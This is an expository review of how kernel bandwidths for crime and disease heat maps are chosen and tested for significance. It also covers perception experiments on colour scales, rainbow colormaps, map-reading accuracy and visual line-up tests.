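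The simplest rule for choosing the bandwidth *h* of a Gaussian kernel is *h* = σ*n*^(−1/6), where σ measures how widely the events are spread and *n* is their number. For 1,000 burglaries with a spread of 5 km, it gives a bandwidth of 1.6 km. Clusters less than about 3.2 km apart would then merge. The rule is so coarse because it assumes that the events form one bell-shaped hill, and few cities have events distributed that way. Davies and colleagues suggest using it only for a first look at the data.

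Least-squares cross-validation makes no such assumption. It chooses the bandwidth that gives the smallest value of

$$\int \hat f_h(x)^2\,dx - \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat f_h^{(-i)}(x_i)$$

Here *f̂ₕ* is the surface made with bandwidth *h*, and *f̂ₕ*^(−*i*) is the surface made without the *i*-th event. The sum rewards a surface that is high where the omitted events happened. The integral penalises spikes, which would otherwise make a very narrow bandwidth score well wherever events lie close together. Up to a constant, the expression estimates the total squared error between the surface and the true density across the map.

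*Fast boundary-aware spatial intensity estimation on complex domains* (2026) still applies a similar criterion, to thefts on Oahu, Hawaii. Davies and colleagues found that cross-validation tends to choose rather small bandwidths for spatial data, which leaves too many bumps in the map. They had better results with a bootstrap method, which treats a very smooth version of the map as the truth, generates artificial data from it, and looks for the bandwidth that best recovers that smooth map.

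A health department that publishes a map has to choose a bandwidth, and the rules for choosing one can give very different values. For the liver disease data, cross-validation of the relative-risk surface gave a bandwidth of 8.05 in the map's units. A rule designed to smooth heavily gave 3.50, and the bootstrap gave 2.50 for the cases and 1.98 for the controls. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the bootstrap values were for the separate densities and the cross-validated one was for their ratio.

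The software often picks the bandwidth. Milic and colleagues applied the default rules from two versions of ArcGIS to the Belgrade robberies. The older rule divides the shorter side of the mapped area by 30, which gave 165 m. The newer rule uses the number and spread of the points and gave 429 m, so updating the program would have made the default bandwidth 2.6 times as wide.

Chainey and colleagues used a program whose exact bandwidth formula was undisclosed. For maps ending on 31 December 2002, it set the bandwidth at 245 m for a year of burglaries and 190 m for a single day. In theory, the single day should have the wider bandwidth, because fewer events need more smoothing. Under the *n*^(−1/6) rule, it should be more than twice as wide as the year's.

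None of these methods can determine how large a hotspot should be for a particular decision. Cross-validation minimises the total error over the map, but the surface may still have the wrong number of peaks or be inaccurate on one reader's street. The bandwidth with the best forecast score depends on which score is used, since the hit rate favours wide bandwidths and the PAI usually favours narrow ones. *Kernel Density Estimation (KDE) vs. Hot Spot Analysis* describes a proposal by Krisp and colleagues for a slider that shows the map at different bandwidths. Readers who used it could at least see which hotspots remain when the bandwidth changes.

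### Testing whether a cluster is real

A significance test asks how often chance alone would produce a peak as high as the one on the map. Davies and colleagues describe a test for relative-risk surfaces that works by shuffling:

1. Put the cases and controls together, keeping their locations.
2. Pick as many points at random as there were cases, and call them cases. The rest become controls.
3. Make a new relative-risk surface from these labels.
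4. Repeat this many times, and count how often the shuffled surface is at least as high as the real one at each place.

If this happens at a given place in 20 of 999 shuffles, the p-value there is (20 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.021. The map-maker can then outline the places where the p-value is below 0.05. Because the shuffled cases come from the same locations as the real cases and controls, a district doesn't count as a cluster merely because it is crowded.

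The main difficulty is that a map has many cells to test. In the random map of 100 cells, a cell picked in advance has only a 1.8% chance of getting four or more events, so a count of four there would be significant by the usual 5% standard. Yet about 84% of such random maps would have at least one cell with four or more events. Chance becomes an unlikely explanation only when a cell has at least six events, which happens somewhere on about one random map in twenty.

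The shuffling test has the same problem when the analyst reads its p-values place by place. If 400 places were independent and none had a raised risk, about 20 would still have p-values below 0.05. Smoothing gives neighbouring places similar values, so the false alarms tend to form patches that look like real hotspots. Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but miss more of the weaker clusters.

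Police and city analysts often use a different test, the Getis-Ord Gi* statistic. It compares the total in a cell and its neighbours with the total expected if the same values were scattered randomly over the map. The result is a z-score, the number of standard deviations the local total lies above or below that expectation. *Crime Hotspot Analysis and Mapping Using Geospatial Technology in Dessie City, Ethiopia* (2025) uses Gi* to separate significant hotspots from cold spots.

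The meaning of a significant result depends on the values tested. If these are burglary counts, a district like area A could be a significant hotspot simply because it has 12,000 households, while area B, with four times the burglary rate, might not be one. The analyst can test rates instead, but rates are unstable in places with few households.

Readers can also learn little from significance tests about why a cluster exists or how long it will last. One burglar who breaks into ten houses on the same street can produce a significant cluster that ends with an arrest. In *Understanding hotspots*, a set of slides for analysts, Chainey writes that kernel density estimation "still only describes a pattern". He recommends adding significance tests and then finding out why the hotspot is there.

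A small p-value does not mean that the difference in risk is large. With 557,660 assaults, as in Chicago, a test could detect differences between neighbourhoods that are far too small to matter to residents.

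## Laboratory experiments on colour

Most heat maps have a legend, but readers also have expectations about which colours mean more. If those expectations are strong enough, readers may pick the wrong patch as the hotspot or take longer to find the right one. Psychologists have often measured these expectations with invented data, because people who know about crime or earthquakes might answer from that knowledge instead of the colours.

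The simplest method is to show people a map without a legend and ask which areas have more of whatever is being mapped. McGranaghan did this in 1989 with American states shaded in blues on white, grey and black backgrounds, as described in *Mapping Color to Meaning in Colormap Data Visualizations* (Schloss, Gramazio and colleagues, 2018). People took the darker states to have more on all three backgrounds, though the tendency was weaker on black. Schloss and colleagues wondered whether these viewers had simply repeated one answer from map to map, so they gave their own participants a legend and timed the answers.

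### Timing the answers

In their first experiment, Schloss and colleagues told 30 students and local residents at Brown University that they would see records of animal sightings on a planet called Sparl. Each record was an eight-by-eight grid in which the rows stood for species, the columns for times of day, and the colour of a cell for the number of sightings. One half of the grid was darker than the other. Viewers pressed an arrow key to show whether there were more sightings early in the day (on the left) or late (on the right), as fast as they could without making mistakes.

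A colour bar beside the grid had "greater" at one end and "fewer" at the other. The experimenters varied the positions of the words and the direction of the bar from trial to trial, so viewers had to look at both. Dark meant more in half of the trials, and light did in the other half. Because the legend always determined the correct answer, the experimenters used response speed to detect viewers' expectations. Over 1,600 trials each, people answered faster when dark meant more. This is the dark-is-more bias, the tendency to assume that darker colours represent larger quantities. Viewers chose the correct side in 97% of trials, so they were reading the legend, but their expectations still affected how quickly they answered.

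The background did not affect this bias when the scale ran from yellow to red, or from black through red and yellow to white. With a blue scale, the bias was weaker on a black background than on a white one. With a grey scale, it was strong on white and disappeared on black.

Schloss and colleagues explain the difference by opacity. On a black background, a grey scale can look like a white film of varying thickness, and people take the thicker parts to mean more, which is called the opaque-is-more bias. On a white background, the darkest colours also look the most opaque, so this bias and the dark-is-more bias lead to the same reading. On a black background, the lightest colours look the most opaque, so the two biases lead to opposite readings. A yellow-to-red scale does not fade into either background, so only the dark-is-more bias applies.

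To measure how closely a scale resembles such a film, they drew a straight line in a standard colour space from the background to the scale's most contrasting colour. Their index is log(*z* + 1), where *z* is the root-mean-square distance of the scale's colours from that line. A low value means the scale fades smoothly into the background. The index correlated almost perfectly with the differences in response time (0.97 on white and −0.999 on black), but each correlation is based on only four colour scales.

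A second experiment, with 30 students in Wisconsin, tested the explanation more directly. Schloss and colleagues blended black, white and blue in pairs to make three scales, and showed each scale on black, white and blue backgrounds. When a scale faded into a light background, people were faster if dark meant more, and when it faded into a dark background, they were faster if light meant more. Scales that did not fade into the background generally produced the dark-is-more bias again. Of these, only the blue-to-white scale on black showed no clear bias, perhaps because the other trials with black backgrounds had influenced the viewers.

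Many online heat maps become transparent where values are low, so the streets show through. On a dark street map, bright hotspots would fit the opaque-is-more bias, but on a pale one they would go against both that bias and the dark-is-more bias. When map-makers fade a colour to show uncertainty, the opaque-is-more bias may lead readers to mistake the faded places for low values.

### Adding hotspots

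The Sparl grids had a darker side and a lighter side but no hotspots. Schott, writing about brain scans in 2010, had suggested that people find the "hottest" area by its position at the centre of a set of rings, whatever its colour. If so, the dark-is-more bias might not matter much on a heat map.

Sibrel, Rathore and colleagues (2020), in *The relation between color and spatial structure for interpreting colormap data visualizations*, tested for two possible biases using smooth maps of animal sightings. Each map had a dark or light hotspot on the left or right, and viewers used the legend to decide which side had more sightings. When the hotspot is light, the two biases predict opposite results. Viewers with a dark-is-more bias should be faster when the legend assigns larger quantities to dark colours. Viewers with a hotspot-is-more bias, who expect the hotspot to have the most sightings,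 should be faster when the legend assigns larger quantities to light colours.

The four experiments used three colour scales: Autumn (yellow to red), Viridis (dark blue through green to yellow) and Hot (black through red and yellow to white). All the viewers were undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

| Experiment | Viewers analysed | Colour scales | Trials in which the hotspot's colour meant "greater" | Faster legend, dark hotspot | Faster legend, light hotspot |
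|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Autumn, Viridis | 50% | Dark is more | Dark is more |
| 2 | 30 | Autumn, Viridis | 77% | Dark is more | No difference |
| 3 | 30 | Hot, Viridis | 77% | Dark is more | No significant difference |
| 4 | 30 | Hot, Viridis, with less noise | 77% | Dark is more | Hot: light is more. Viridis: no significant difference |

In experiment 1, the hotspots did not detectably change the bias. Sibrel and colleagues had not expected this, and suggested that viewers had learned to ignore hotspots because their colour represented larger quantities only half the time. Dark colours also represented larger quantities only half the time, yet viewers did not learn to ignore darkness. The bias also held for scrambled versions of the maps, which had no hotspots but were still darker on one side.

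For experiment 2, the researchers made the hotspot a better guide to the answer, and the two biases cancelled each other out when the hotspot was light. When asked to point out the hotspots on maps without legends, these viewers got 89% right, so the hotspots were visible, if not always obvious. Experiment 3 replaced Autumn with Hot, which has more contrast, and viewers leaned towards "light is more" for light hotspots, but not by enough to rule out chance. The hotspot-is-more bias outweighed the other bias only in experiment 4, which also had cleaner hotspots, and then only with Hot.

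Even so, in experiments 2 to 4, when the hotspot stood for the larger quantity, viewers answered faster if it was dark than if it was light.

On a real density map, the centre of a hotspot always has more events than its surroundings, so it is a more reliable guide than in any of these experiments. Sibrel and colleagues did not test a hotspot that always marked the higher values, because viewers would probably have stopped reading the legend. Some readers of crime maps may ignore the legend too, and they would usually still find the right places. They could go wrong on a map with a bright-is-more scale where busy streets surround a quiet park. The park would be a dark patch inside bright rings, and both biases could lead a reader to mistake it for a hotspot.

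### Slow answers and wrong answers

The differences in Sibrel and colleagues' experiments were about 100 milliseconds, which hardly matters to someone studying a map at home. But they reply that their viewers were concentrating hard, and that the differences might be larger for someone who glances up from a phone during a lecture just before the slide changes. *Divided Attention Amplifies the Importance of Expectation-Aligned Visualization Design* (2026) supports them. As its title indicates, matching a design to people's expectations matters more when their attention is divided. It also describes a high-is-more bias, the expectation that larger quantities are at the top of the legend. In an experiment it reviews, the dark-is-more bias had a stronger effect when the legend was arranged that way.

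These response times don't show how often an unexpected colour scale leads to a wrong answer, because the researchers removed trials with errors before comparing speeds. They also removed viewers who were right less than 90% of the time. That excluded six of the 36 students in Schloss and colleagues' second experiment, and 17 of the 173 people Sibrel and colleagues recruited. Some of those excluded were probably bored after hundreds of trials. But the task had only two possible answers and the legend was always in view, so some may have been people who have trouble reading heat maps.

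The experiments were also limited to judgements of quantity. Nobody asked the students whether the animals were dangerous or which side of the map they would rather visit, so the Sparl response times cannot show how many people mistake density for risk.

It is also unclear how far the results apply beyond students. Schloss and colleagues note that dark-is-more became a convention for statistical maps in the early 1900s, so people may have learned it from maps. They may also have learned it from seeing that more ink makes a page darker. Radiologists and neuroscientists often work with images in which light means more, and might expect the opposite. Police analysts who spend all day looking at bright hotspots on a dark screen might too, but these experiments did not include any.

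### Sunshine, shade and wildfire

Many things on real maps have a natural colour, unlike animal sightings on Sparl. Schoenlein, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Effects of Direct and Relational Associations for Visual Communication*, tested what happens when a subject's usual colour is light. First, 32 online workers rated how strongly they associated each of 71 colours with sunshine and with shade. Then 187 other people looked at coloured grids without legends and judged which side had more sunshine or more shade.

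People almost always chose the darker side when asked about shade, but their answers about sunshine depended on the colours. If the light end of the scale was much more strongly associated with sunshine than the dark end, they tended to choose the lighter side. If neither end was strongly associated with sunshine, they tended to choose the darker side. In a follow-up with 655 people, participants chose the lighter side almost every time once the difference in association was large enough.

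The third experiment covered wildfire, ocean water and glacial ice, with 1,284 people and 21 colour scales for each subject. Schoenlein and colleagues used it to fit a model in which people compare two ways of matching colours to quantities and choose the better one. In simplified form, the scores are

$$M_{\text{dark}} = 0.7\,[a(\text{more, dark}) + a(\text{none, light})] + 0.3 \times 2d$$

$$M_{\text{light}} = 0.7\,[a(\text{more, light}) + a(\text{none, dark})]$$

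Here *a* is the strength of an association, such as that between "a lot of sunshine" and pale yellow, and *d* is how clearly one end of the scale looks darker than the other. Both run from 0 to 1. The factor of 2 is there because the dark-is-more bias favours both pairings, dark with more and light with none. The weights of 0.7 and 0.3 best fitted people's answers.

Suppose a sunshine map runs from pale yellow to dark blue. People associate yellow with a lot of sunshine at 0.9 and blue with no sunshine at 0.7, while the opposite pairings get only 0.1 each. If *d* is 1, "dark is more" scores 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.74 and "light is more" scores 0.7 × 1.6 = 1.12, so the model predicts that people will choose the lighter side. For sightings on Sparl, where every association might be 0.5, "dark is more" scores 1.3 and "light is more" scores 0.7, so the model predicts that people will choose the darker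 side.

The model's predictions correlated with the answers of people whose data were not used to fit it, at 0.83 for wildfire, 0.72 for ocean water and 0.55 for glacial ice. Schoenlein and colleagues suspect the correlation was lower for ice because some of the ice maps seemed to fade into the white background, which would trigger the opaque-is-more bias. The weights come from only three topics, and none of them concerns crime or disease. The researchers expect the dark-is-more bias to dominate for topics with no usual colour. These maps had no legends, so the results show what people guess, and a clear legend might correct many of those guesses.

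Colours can also suggest a mood, and some readers of hazard maps take blue to mean "safe". *Affective Color Scales for Colormap Data Visualizations* (2025) investigates whether a map's emotional tone comes only from its colour scale or also from how much of the map each colour covers. If coverage matters, an analyst who lowers the cut-off for red could make a map of the same city feel more alarming.

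### Reading a value from its colour

Readers who know which end of the colour scale is high can find a hotspot, but they need more than that to work out how high it is. Molina, Middel and Vázquez (2023) tested this in *Effect of color palettes in heatmaps perception* with 85 people recruited through an online panel and social networks. Their heat maps were tables of 30 rows and 30 columns rather than smooth surfaces, and the colours showed the number of bicycles at a station on a given day, up to 50.

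Viewers estimated the value of a circled cell in one task and looked for a cell with a given value in another. They used two colour scales, Blues (a single hue from light to dark) and Viridis, each in a continuous and a binned version. Estimates were more accurate with Viridis than with Blues. They tended to be too low with Blues and too high with Viridis.

The results for binning were less consistent. When Molina and colleagues pooled the two colour scales, binned versions gave better estimates than continuous ones, but the best of the four maps was continuous Viridis. In the search task, continuous scales were slightly more accurate (*p* = 0.045), and the choice between Blues and Viridis made no significant difference. The study also excluded people whose average error in training was above 20 on the 50-point range, so it too provides little evidence about the weakest readers.

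On a smooth surface, a colour's surroundings also affect how it looks. The same medium blue seems darker in a pale area than in a dark one, which can mislead someone matching it to the legend. Green still looks green next to yellow or blue, which is one argument for the disputed rainbow colour scale.

### The dispute over rainbow scales

A rainbow scale, such as the widely used *jet*, typically runs from blue through green and yellow to red. Critics object that the colours have no obvious order, since nobody can tell without a legend whether green should come before or after blue. They also object that the scale creates false edges. If burglary density rises steadily along a street, a rainbow map may show green, yellow and red stretches, and the reader may think something changes at each border. Eos, a magazine for earth scientists, published a complaint that rainbow scales can "wash out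 oceans of data in glaring neon green".

Reda's *Rainbow Colormaps* reviews the experiments for and against rainbow colour scales. Doctors diagnosed heart disease less accurately with a rainbow scale than with a diverging one, and climate scientists estimated average values less accurately when using a rainbow scale. But rainbow scales did well when people had to read off a value or judge how much a surface varied. The amount of fine detail in the data also matters, and *Graphical Perception of Continuous Quantitative Maps*, by Reda, Nalawade and Ansah-Koi, studies how it interacts with the choice of colour scale.

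*Rainbows Revisited* (Reda and Szafir, 2020) reports a more surprising result in favour of rainbow colour maps. In the experiment, 180 online workers saw sets of four smooth maps. Three were random samples from the same underlying pattern and one came from a slightly different pattern, and the workers had to find the odd one out. This is like judging whether burglary has really moved since last year or the map has changed only by chance. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

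| Type of colour scale | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Rainbow | 69.1% |
| Several hues in one direction, such as Viridis | 67.4% |
| Diverging | 66.2% |
| Single hue | 63.3% |

Reda and Szafir think that colour names explain the ranking. It is easier to remember that one map has a large yellow patch on the left than that it has a large patch of slightly lighter blue. They scored each colour scale by dividing it into eight steps and adding up how differently people name the colours at the two ends of each step:

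$$\text{name variation} = \sum_{i=1}^{8}\left[1 - \cos(T_{i-1}, T_i)\right]$$

*T* lists how often people in a large online survey gave each name to a colour. The step adds nothing if people give the two colours the same names equally often (a cosine of 1), and adds 1 if they never use the same name for both. Each extra point of name variation raised the odds of a correct answer by about 7%. Jet scores about two points more than Viridis, which raises the odds by about 15%. Reda, Salvi and colleagues (2021), in *Color Nameability Predicts Inference Accuracy in Spatial Visualizations*, also found that colours with familiar names help, especially on smooth maps.

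Reda and Szafir tested whether rainbow colour scales, which may create false edges, also make people see differences between maps that are not there. Their experiment, with another 60 people, included sets of four maps that all came from the same pattern. The rainbow scale did not cause more false alarms than the other scales. The experiment did not measure whether people misread a single map, as a resident would who took the border between green and yellow for the edge of a dangerous area.

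Colourful scales also have a drawback. Reda made sets of six maps with two odd ones out, one in which the large patches had shifted and one in which a small, faint, bean-shaped feature had changed. Viewers could choose only one map, so their choices show which kind of change they noticed more easily. The table gives the results for the 68 people in the first experiment, counting only trials in which they found one of the two odd maps.

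| Colour scale | Chose the map with the shifted patches |
|---|---|
| *Jet* | 87% |
| Blue to orange, diverging | 78% |
| Viridis | 60% |
| Single-hue blue | 50% |

With more colourful scales, people noticed the overall pattern but were more likely to miss small features. In a second experiment, Reda used three scales with nearly the same range of lightness but different numbers of hues, and found the same trend. The number of distinct colours therefore seems to matter more than anything specific to rainbow scales. A police commander comparing this year's burglary map with last year's might do well with a colourful scale, while an analyst looking for a small new cluster might prefer a single hue. Some rainbow colours are also hard for people with colour-vision deficiency to tell apart, which is a problem for public maps.

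Instead of choosing one colour scale, a designer can offer both. In Reda's third experiment, 70 people looked for the one odd map in each set and could switch between single-hue blue and blue-to-orange as often as they liked. The half who hardly ever switched found the odd map 38% of the time, compared with 64% for those who switched often. But the frequent switchers chose to switch, and they spent about 23 seconds on each set instead of 16, so some of their advantage may come from trying harder.

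## Experiments on reading values and clusters from heat maps

Most of the colour experiments asked viewers which side of a picture had more of something, or which picture was different. Someone looking at a heat map of burglaries usually has harder questions, such as which district has the most, roughly how many it has, or whether a dark patch is a real cluster or could easily be due to chance.

### Windmills in Polish districts

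Słomska-Przech, Panecki and Pokojski (2022), in *User Study of Heat Maps with Different Levels of Generalisation*, asked 412 Polish high-school pupils aged 16 to 20 questions of the first two kinds. The pupils took the test online during geography or computing lessons. The maps showed early nineteenth-century windmills (called wind turbines in the study) in districts whose borders the researchers had slightly altered. Each pupil used maps with only one kernel radius, either 10, 20, 30 or 40 pixels, with about 100 pupils assigned to each.

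Pupils did six tasks. Three were multiple choice, with four possible answers each. In these, pupils compared several districts and picked one, judged how a line across the map divided the windmills, and chose the best estimate of a number of windmills. In the other three, they wrote down their own estimate, sorted districts from most windmills to fewest, and marked a district on the map.

Only 20% of the answers were right. The table gives the percentages for the whole test and for the four tasks in which the radius made a significant difference.

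| Task | 10 pixels | 20 pixels | 30 pixels | 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare districts (four options) | 24% | 24% | 2% | 1% |
| Judge the split across a line (four options) | 43% | 47% | 37% | 17% |
| Sort districts | 20% | 19% | 7% | 12% |
| Write down a number of windmills | 9% | 2% | 2% | 17% |
| All six tasks | 24% | 25% | 16% | 15% |

A pupil who guessed on the three four-option questions and got everything else wrong would average 12.5% on the whole test. The groups with the two smoother maps scored only slightly higher.

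If 100 pupils in the district comparison had picked one of the four answers at random, about 25 would have been right, and the chance of two or fewer being right is about one in five billion. So the pupils with the smoother maps weren't guessing. Something on those maps led nearly all of them to reject the right answer. The 24% on the sharper maps is hard to interpret because guessing would give about the same result. Perhaps most of those pupils guessed, or perhaps a quarter read the map properly and the rest made the same mistake as the other groups.

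One possible cause is the smoothing, which can put a peak between two clusters, as it did with the burglaries. If the right answer depended on where the windmills stood, a pupil could have read the 40-pixel surface correctly and still picked the wrong district. The mistake would then be trusting the surface without considering its settings, which is the third of the four misreadings.

Another possible cause is that readers mistook density for a count. A district of 1,000 square kilometres with two windmills per 100 square kilometres has 20 of them, while a district of 200 square kilometres with five per 100 has only 10. The smaller district is darker but has half as many windmills. The sorting task was about numbers, so anyone who sorted the districts by colour would get such pairs wrong. This could explain some of the low scores on every version of the map, but not why the scores fell as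 the radius grew.

The pupils did not notice that they were having trouble with the smoother maps. They rated the tasks easier with those maps and thought they had worked faster, although the average time per task was about 25 seconds with every radius. In the district comparison, the 40-pixel group rated the task easier than each of the other three groups, but only 1% of them got it right. They also felt quicker than the 20- and 30-pixel groups, although the group with the sharpest map was the fastest.

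When participants had to write down a number of windmills, the pattern reversed, and the group with the smoothest map did best. Słomska-Przech and colleagues suggest that it helps to have the windmills either grouped into large patches or shown in full detail, and that the radii in between provide neither. That may be right, but even the best group got only 17% right, and a different map or number might have produced another order. The 30-pixel group was the fastest at this task. It also felt faster than the 10-pixel group, although it got 2% right and the 10-pixel group got 9%.

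At the end, the pupils saw all four versions and ranked them by how well each represented the differences across the area. Most (57%) ranked the sharpest map first. Only 5% chose the 20-pixel map, although it had a slightly higher score than the others. In 2018, Netek and colleagues surveyed cartographers and members of the public about heat maps of traffic accidents and also found that people preferred small radii. Map-makers may therefore get a sensible answer if they ask readers which map looks most informative, but they may end up with the most misleading version if they ask which is easiest to use.

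The radius had a weak effect over the whole test, with a Cramér's V of 0.11 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Going from a smooth map to a sharp one raised the score from about one in six to one in four, so a smaller radius alone would not have made these maps easy to read. Interactivity may help more. In earlier work by Roth and colleagues, people with interactive heat maps got about 90% of answers right. The Polish maps were static, so the pupils couldn't zoom in or look up a value.

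### Dots, heat maps and outlines

Matching a heat map to its data is much easier than reading numbers off it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Phoenixmap*, showed 52 college students dot maps and asked them to find the heat map made from the same points. With eight maps that all had different outlines, the students matched 94% correctly. With 16 maps in groups of four that shared an outline, they matched 92% correctly, although only the pattern inside the outline distinguished the maps within each group.

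The researchers ran the study to test the Phoenixmap, a new kind of map they had invented. It shows only the outline of the area where events happened, and the line is thicker where there are more events on its inner side. The students matched 96% of Phoenixmaps correctly in both tasks. They were about ten seconds slower than with heat maps in the first task and slightly faster in the second.

A second experiment asked the same students to rank five circles on a map from densest to sparsest. The score was Spearman's rank correlation, which for five items is

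$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{20}$$

where *d* is the difference between the rank a student gave a circle and its true rank. A perfect answer scores 1 and a completely reversed one scores −1. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking costs 0.1.

| Type of map | Average rank correlation | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Dot map | 0.61 | 16.8 seconds |
| Heat map | 0.78 | 18.0 seconds |
| Phoenixmap | 0.92 | 16.9 seconds |

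The heat-map score is about what a student would get by swapping two pairs of neighbours. The scores varied a lot (a standard deviation of 0.41), so some students must have been much further off. Heat maps did better than dot maps here, a result to consider alongside the windmill one. Smoothing helps people see where dots are densest when there are too many to count and they start to overlap.

Many of the errors with heat maps occurred because students ranked a circle by the colour that took up most of it, and some ignored the lighter shades. Suppose 60% of one circle is red, at 100 events per square kilometre, and the rest is pale, at 10, so its average is 64. Another circle is orange throughout, at 75. A student who goes by the dominant colour will put the red circle first, but the orange one has more events. A resident could make the same mistake when comparing a police precinct that has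 a large red patch and pale suburbs with one that is orange throughout.

For the third experiment, Zhao and colleagues recruited 64 people, half of them new, and asked them to estimate the density of each circle as a number, using a legend. The average error was 18.2 with heat maps and 10.1 with Phoenixmaps. The published p-value for this difference, 2.5 × 10⁻²⁴, is far too small because the test treated all 1,088 estimates as independent, although each person made 17 of them. The advantage may well still be real, since people generally judge widths more accurately than colours. The gap was smaller (7.3 against 5.2) in the middle of the map, where a Phoenixmap reader has to combine the thickness of the line on several sides.

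The outline is still not a good replacement for a crime map, because it cannot show a gap in the middle of a distribution or two separate clusters inside the same border. Zhao and colleagues accept that a heat map is better for those. The outline's inventors also ran the tests themselves and trained everyone to read their design. The more useful finding for heat maps is that the same kind of reader can recognise a pattern well but does worse at putting a number on it.

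Readers who judge density correctly still need to know how many people live in a place to judge risk. Besançon, Cooper and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of Visualization Methods for Population Statistics Based on Choropleth Maps*, tested ways to show unemployment rates in French departments together with population, including transparency, three-dimensional columns and areas resized to match their populations. Among 60 participants, accuracy was low on tasks that involved both quantities, although the three-dimensional maps showed some promise. Adding population to a map therefore does not guarantee that readers will take it into account. The researchers then tested finer-grained versions with another 47 people, including one that laid a heat map of population over the shaded areas.

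### Testing the experts' advice

Cartographers have many opinions about heat maps but little published guidance. For *In the Hot Seat*, a master's thesis at Portland State University, McKinney-Wise (2023) had a panel of cartographers develop guidelines through a questionnaire and two online focus groups. This process was a modified version of the Delphi method, a structured way of bringing experts towards agreement. McKinney-Wise then used an online survey of reference librarians at American public libraries to test the advice on colour schemes and search radius.

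The librarians answered more accurately with a scale from blue to red than with one from blue to yellow. Colour had a significant effect on the number of correct answers, and so did the combination of colour and radius. A radius that works well with one colour scale may therefore work less well with another. An experiment that varies only one of the two, like the Polish study, can miss this.

McKinney-Wise tested librarians, who help people find and use information for a living. Even some of them had gaps in their basic knowledge of heat maps, and McKinney-Wise concluded that map users need more education as well as better maps.

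### Picking the real map out of a line-up

Whether a patch on the map is a real cluster is a different sort of question, because the reader can see the patch perfectly well and still be wrong about it. The usual way to test this is a "line-up", which Buja, Cook and colleagues proposed in 2009. It resembles an identity parade in a police station:

1. The analyst decides what the data would look like if there were no pattern. For a map of districts, this can mean that each value is equally likely to turn up in any district.
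2. A computer makes a set of decoys by shuffling the real values among the districts.
3. It draws every decoy in the same style as the real map and puts the real one at a random position among them.
4. A viewer who has never seen the real map picks the one that looks most different.

If the real map has no more pattern than the shuffled decoys, a viewer who sees *m* maps has a 1 in *m* chance of picking it. *The Landscape of College-level Data Visualization Courses* (2024) describes a classroom example with 25 maps of unemployment in the 48 contiguous American states, 24 of them shuffled. A student who picks the real one has in effect carried out a significance test with a p-value of 1/25, or 0.04. The paper also reports that students are often surprised by how much clustering the shuffled maps seem to have.

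In *Map Line-ups*, Wickham, Cook and colleagues (2014) invite readers to find the real map of cancer deaths in Texas among six, and tell anyone who succeeds that they have provided formal statistical evidence of a spatial pattern. A line-up this small is a weak test, because one person in six would succeed by luck. Two people who independently pick the real map provide better evidence, since the chance of that is 1 in 36. With 20 maps and five viewers, two correct picks are enough, because at least two would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. This calculation assumes that viewers choose independently, but in practice they may all see the same decoy maps, and one odd-looking decoy can attract everybody.

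*Graphical inference for infovis*, by Wickham, Cook and colleagues, pairs the line-up with a second exercise called the "Rorschach", after the inkblot test. Viewers describe what they see in pictures that all come from random data. This teaches them how much apparent structure chance can produce, which is useful to know before looking at the real data.

People can be good at reading line-ups. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) reviews experiments in which Majumder, Hofmann and Cook compared viewers with a t-test, the standard test for whether an effect differs from zero. In simple cases, viewers detected real effects about as often as the t-test did. When the researchers contaminated the data so that the t-test's assumptions no longer held, viewers did much better than the t-test. These experiments used statistical graphs, though, and maps are harder to read.

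In a line-up for a burglary heat map, shuffling districts would not be enough to make the decoy maps. The analyst could instead scatter the same number of burglaries at random among the town's households, then smooth them with the same bandwidth as the real map and use the same colours. If the burglaries were scattered evenly over the ground, viewers could pick out the real map just because more burglaries happen in a crowded town centre. A line-up avoids the false alarms that come from calculating a p-value for each cell, because viewers judge the whole map at once, but a correct choice does not show which of the patches is real.

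### How different two maps have to be

Beecham, Dykes and colleagues (2017), in *Map LineUps*, object to decoys made by pure shuffling. Neighbouring places nearly always have similar incomes, house prices or crime rates, so a fully shuffled map looks implausible and almost any real map stands out from it. Picking out the real map therefore tells a geographer little new. They prefer decoys with a realistic amount of clustering. For example, an analyst who thinks crime has become more clustered over ten years could make decoys as clustered as the old map and see whether the new map still stands out.

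The same reasoning applies outside geography. *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference* (2014) describes an election line-up with decoys simulated from the opinion polls. The viewer judges whether the actual result was out of line with the polls, rather than whether the votes were random, which nobody believes.

Realistic decoys make the task harder, so Beecham and colleagues measured how large a difference in clustering people can see. Their measure was Moran's *I*, which compares the value in each district with those of its neighbours:

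$$I = \frac{n}{\sum_i\sum_j w_{ij}} \cdot \frac{\sum_i\sum_j w_{ij}(z_i-\bar z)(z_j-\bar z)}{\sum_i (z_i-\bar z)^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of districts, *zᵢ* is the value in district *i*, *z̄* is the average, and the weight *wᵢⱼ* is how much districts *i* and *j* count as neighbours. When two neighbours are both above average or both below it, the product of their differences from the average is positive, which raises *I*. For four districts in a row, with a weight of 1 for those that touch and 0 for the rest, *I* is 0.33 if they have 10, 10, 0 and 0 burglaries, and −1 if they have 10, 0, 10 and 0. Shuffled maps have an *I* near 0, and strongly clustered ones approach 1.

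In the experiment, 361 online workers saw two maps side by side and picked the more clustered one. The difference in *I* usually shrank by 0.05 after each correct answer and grew by 0.15 after each mistake. Since a mistake undoes three correct answers, the process settles at a difference the person can spot about 75% of the time. The maps had about 50 areas each, either in a regular grid or in the shapes of real British census areas.

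| Shape of the areas | Median difference in *I* needed |
|---|---|
| Regular grid | 0.19 |
| Real areas of similar size | 0.23 |
| Real areas of very different sizes | 0.28 |

These differences are large, since most real maps would fall between 0 and 1 on this scale. By these medians, a police commander comparing maps with values of 0.5 and 0.6 would pick the more clustered one less than 75% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. The task was easier when the maps were strongly clustered to begin with.

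Areas of unequal size may make clustering harder to judge because large ones catch the eye, while small ones, which often lie in crowded city centres, have more influence on *I*. Thresholds also varied a lot between people. For the most irregular maps, the amount of clustering explained only 13% of the variation in thresholds, and adding differences between people raised this to 51%. Beecham and colleagues removed estimates from people who had been right 55% of the time or less, since they may have been clicking through without trying. As in the colour experiments, this probably also removed some of the weakest readers.

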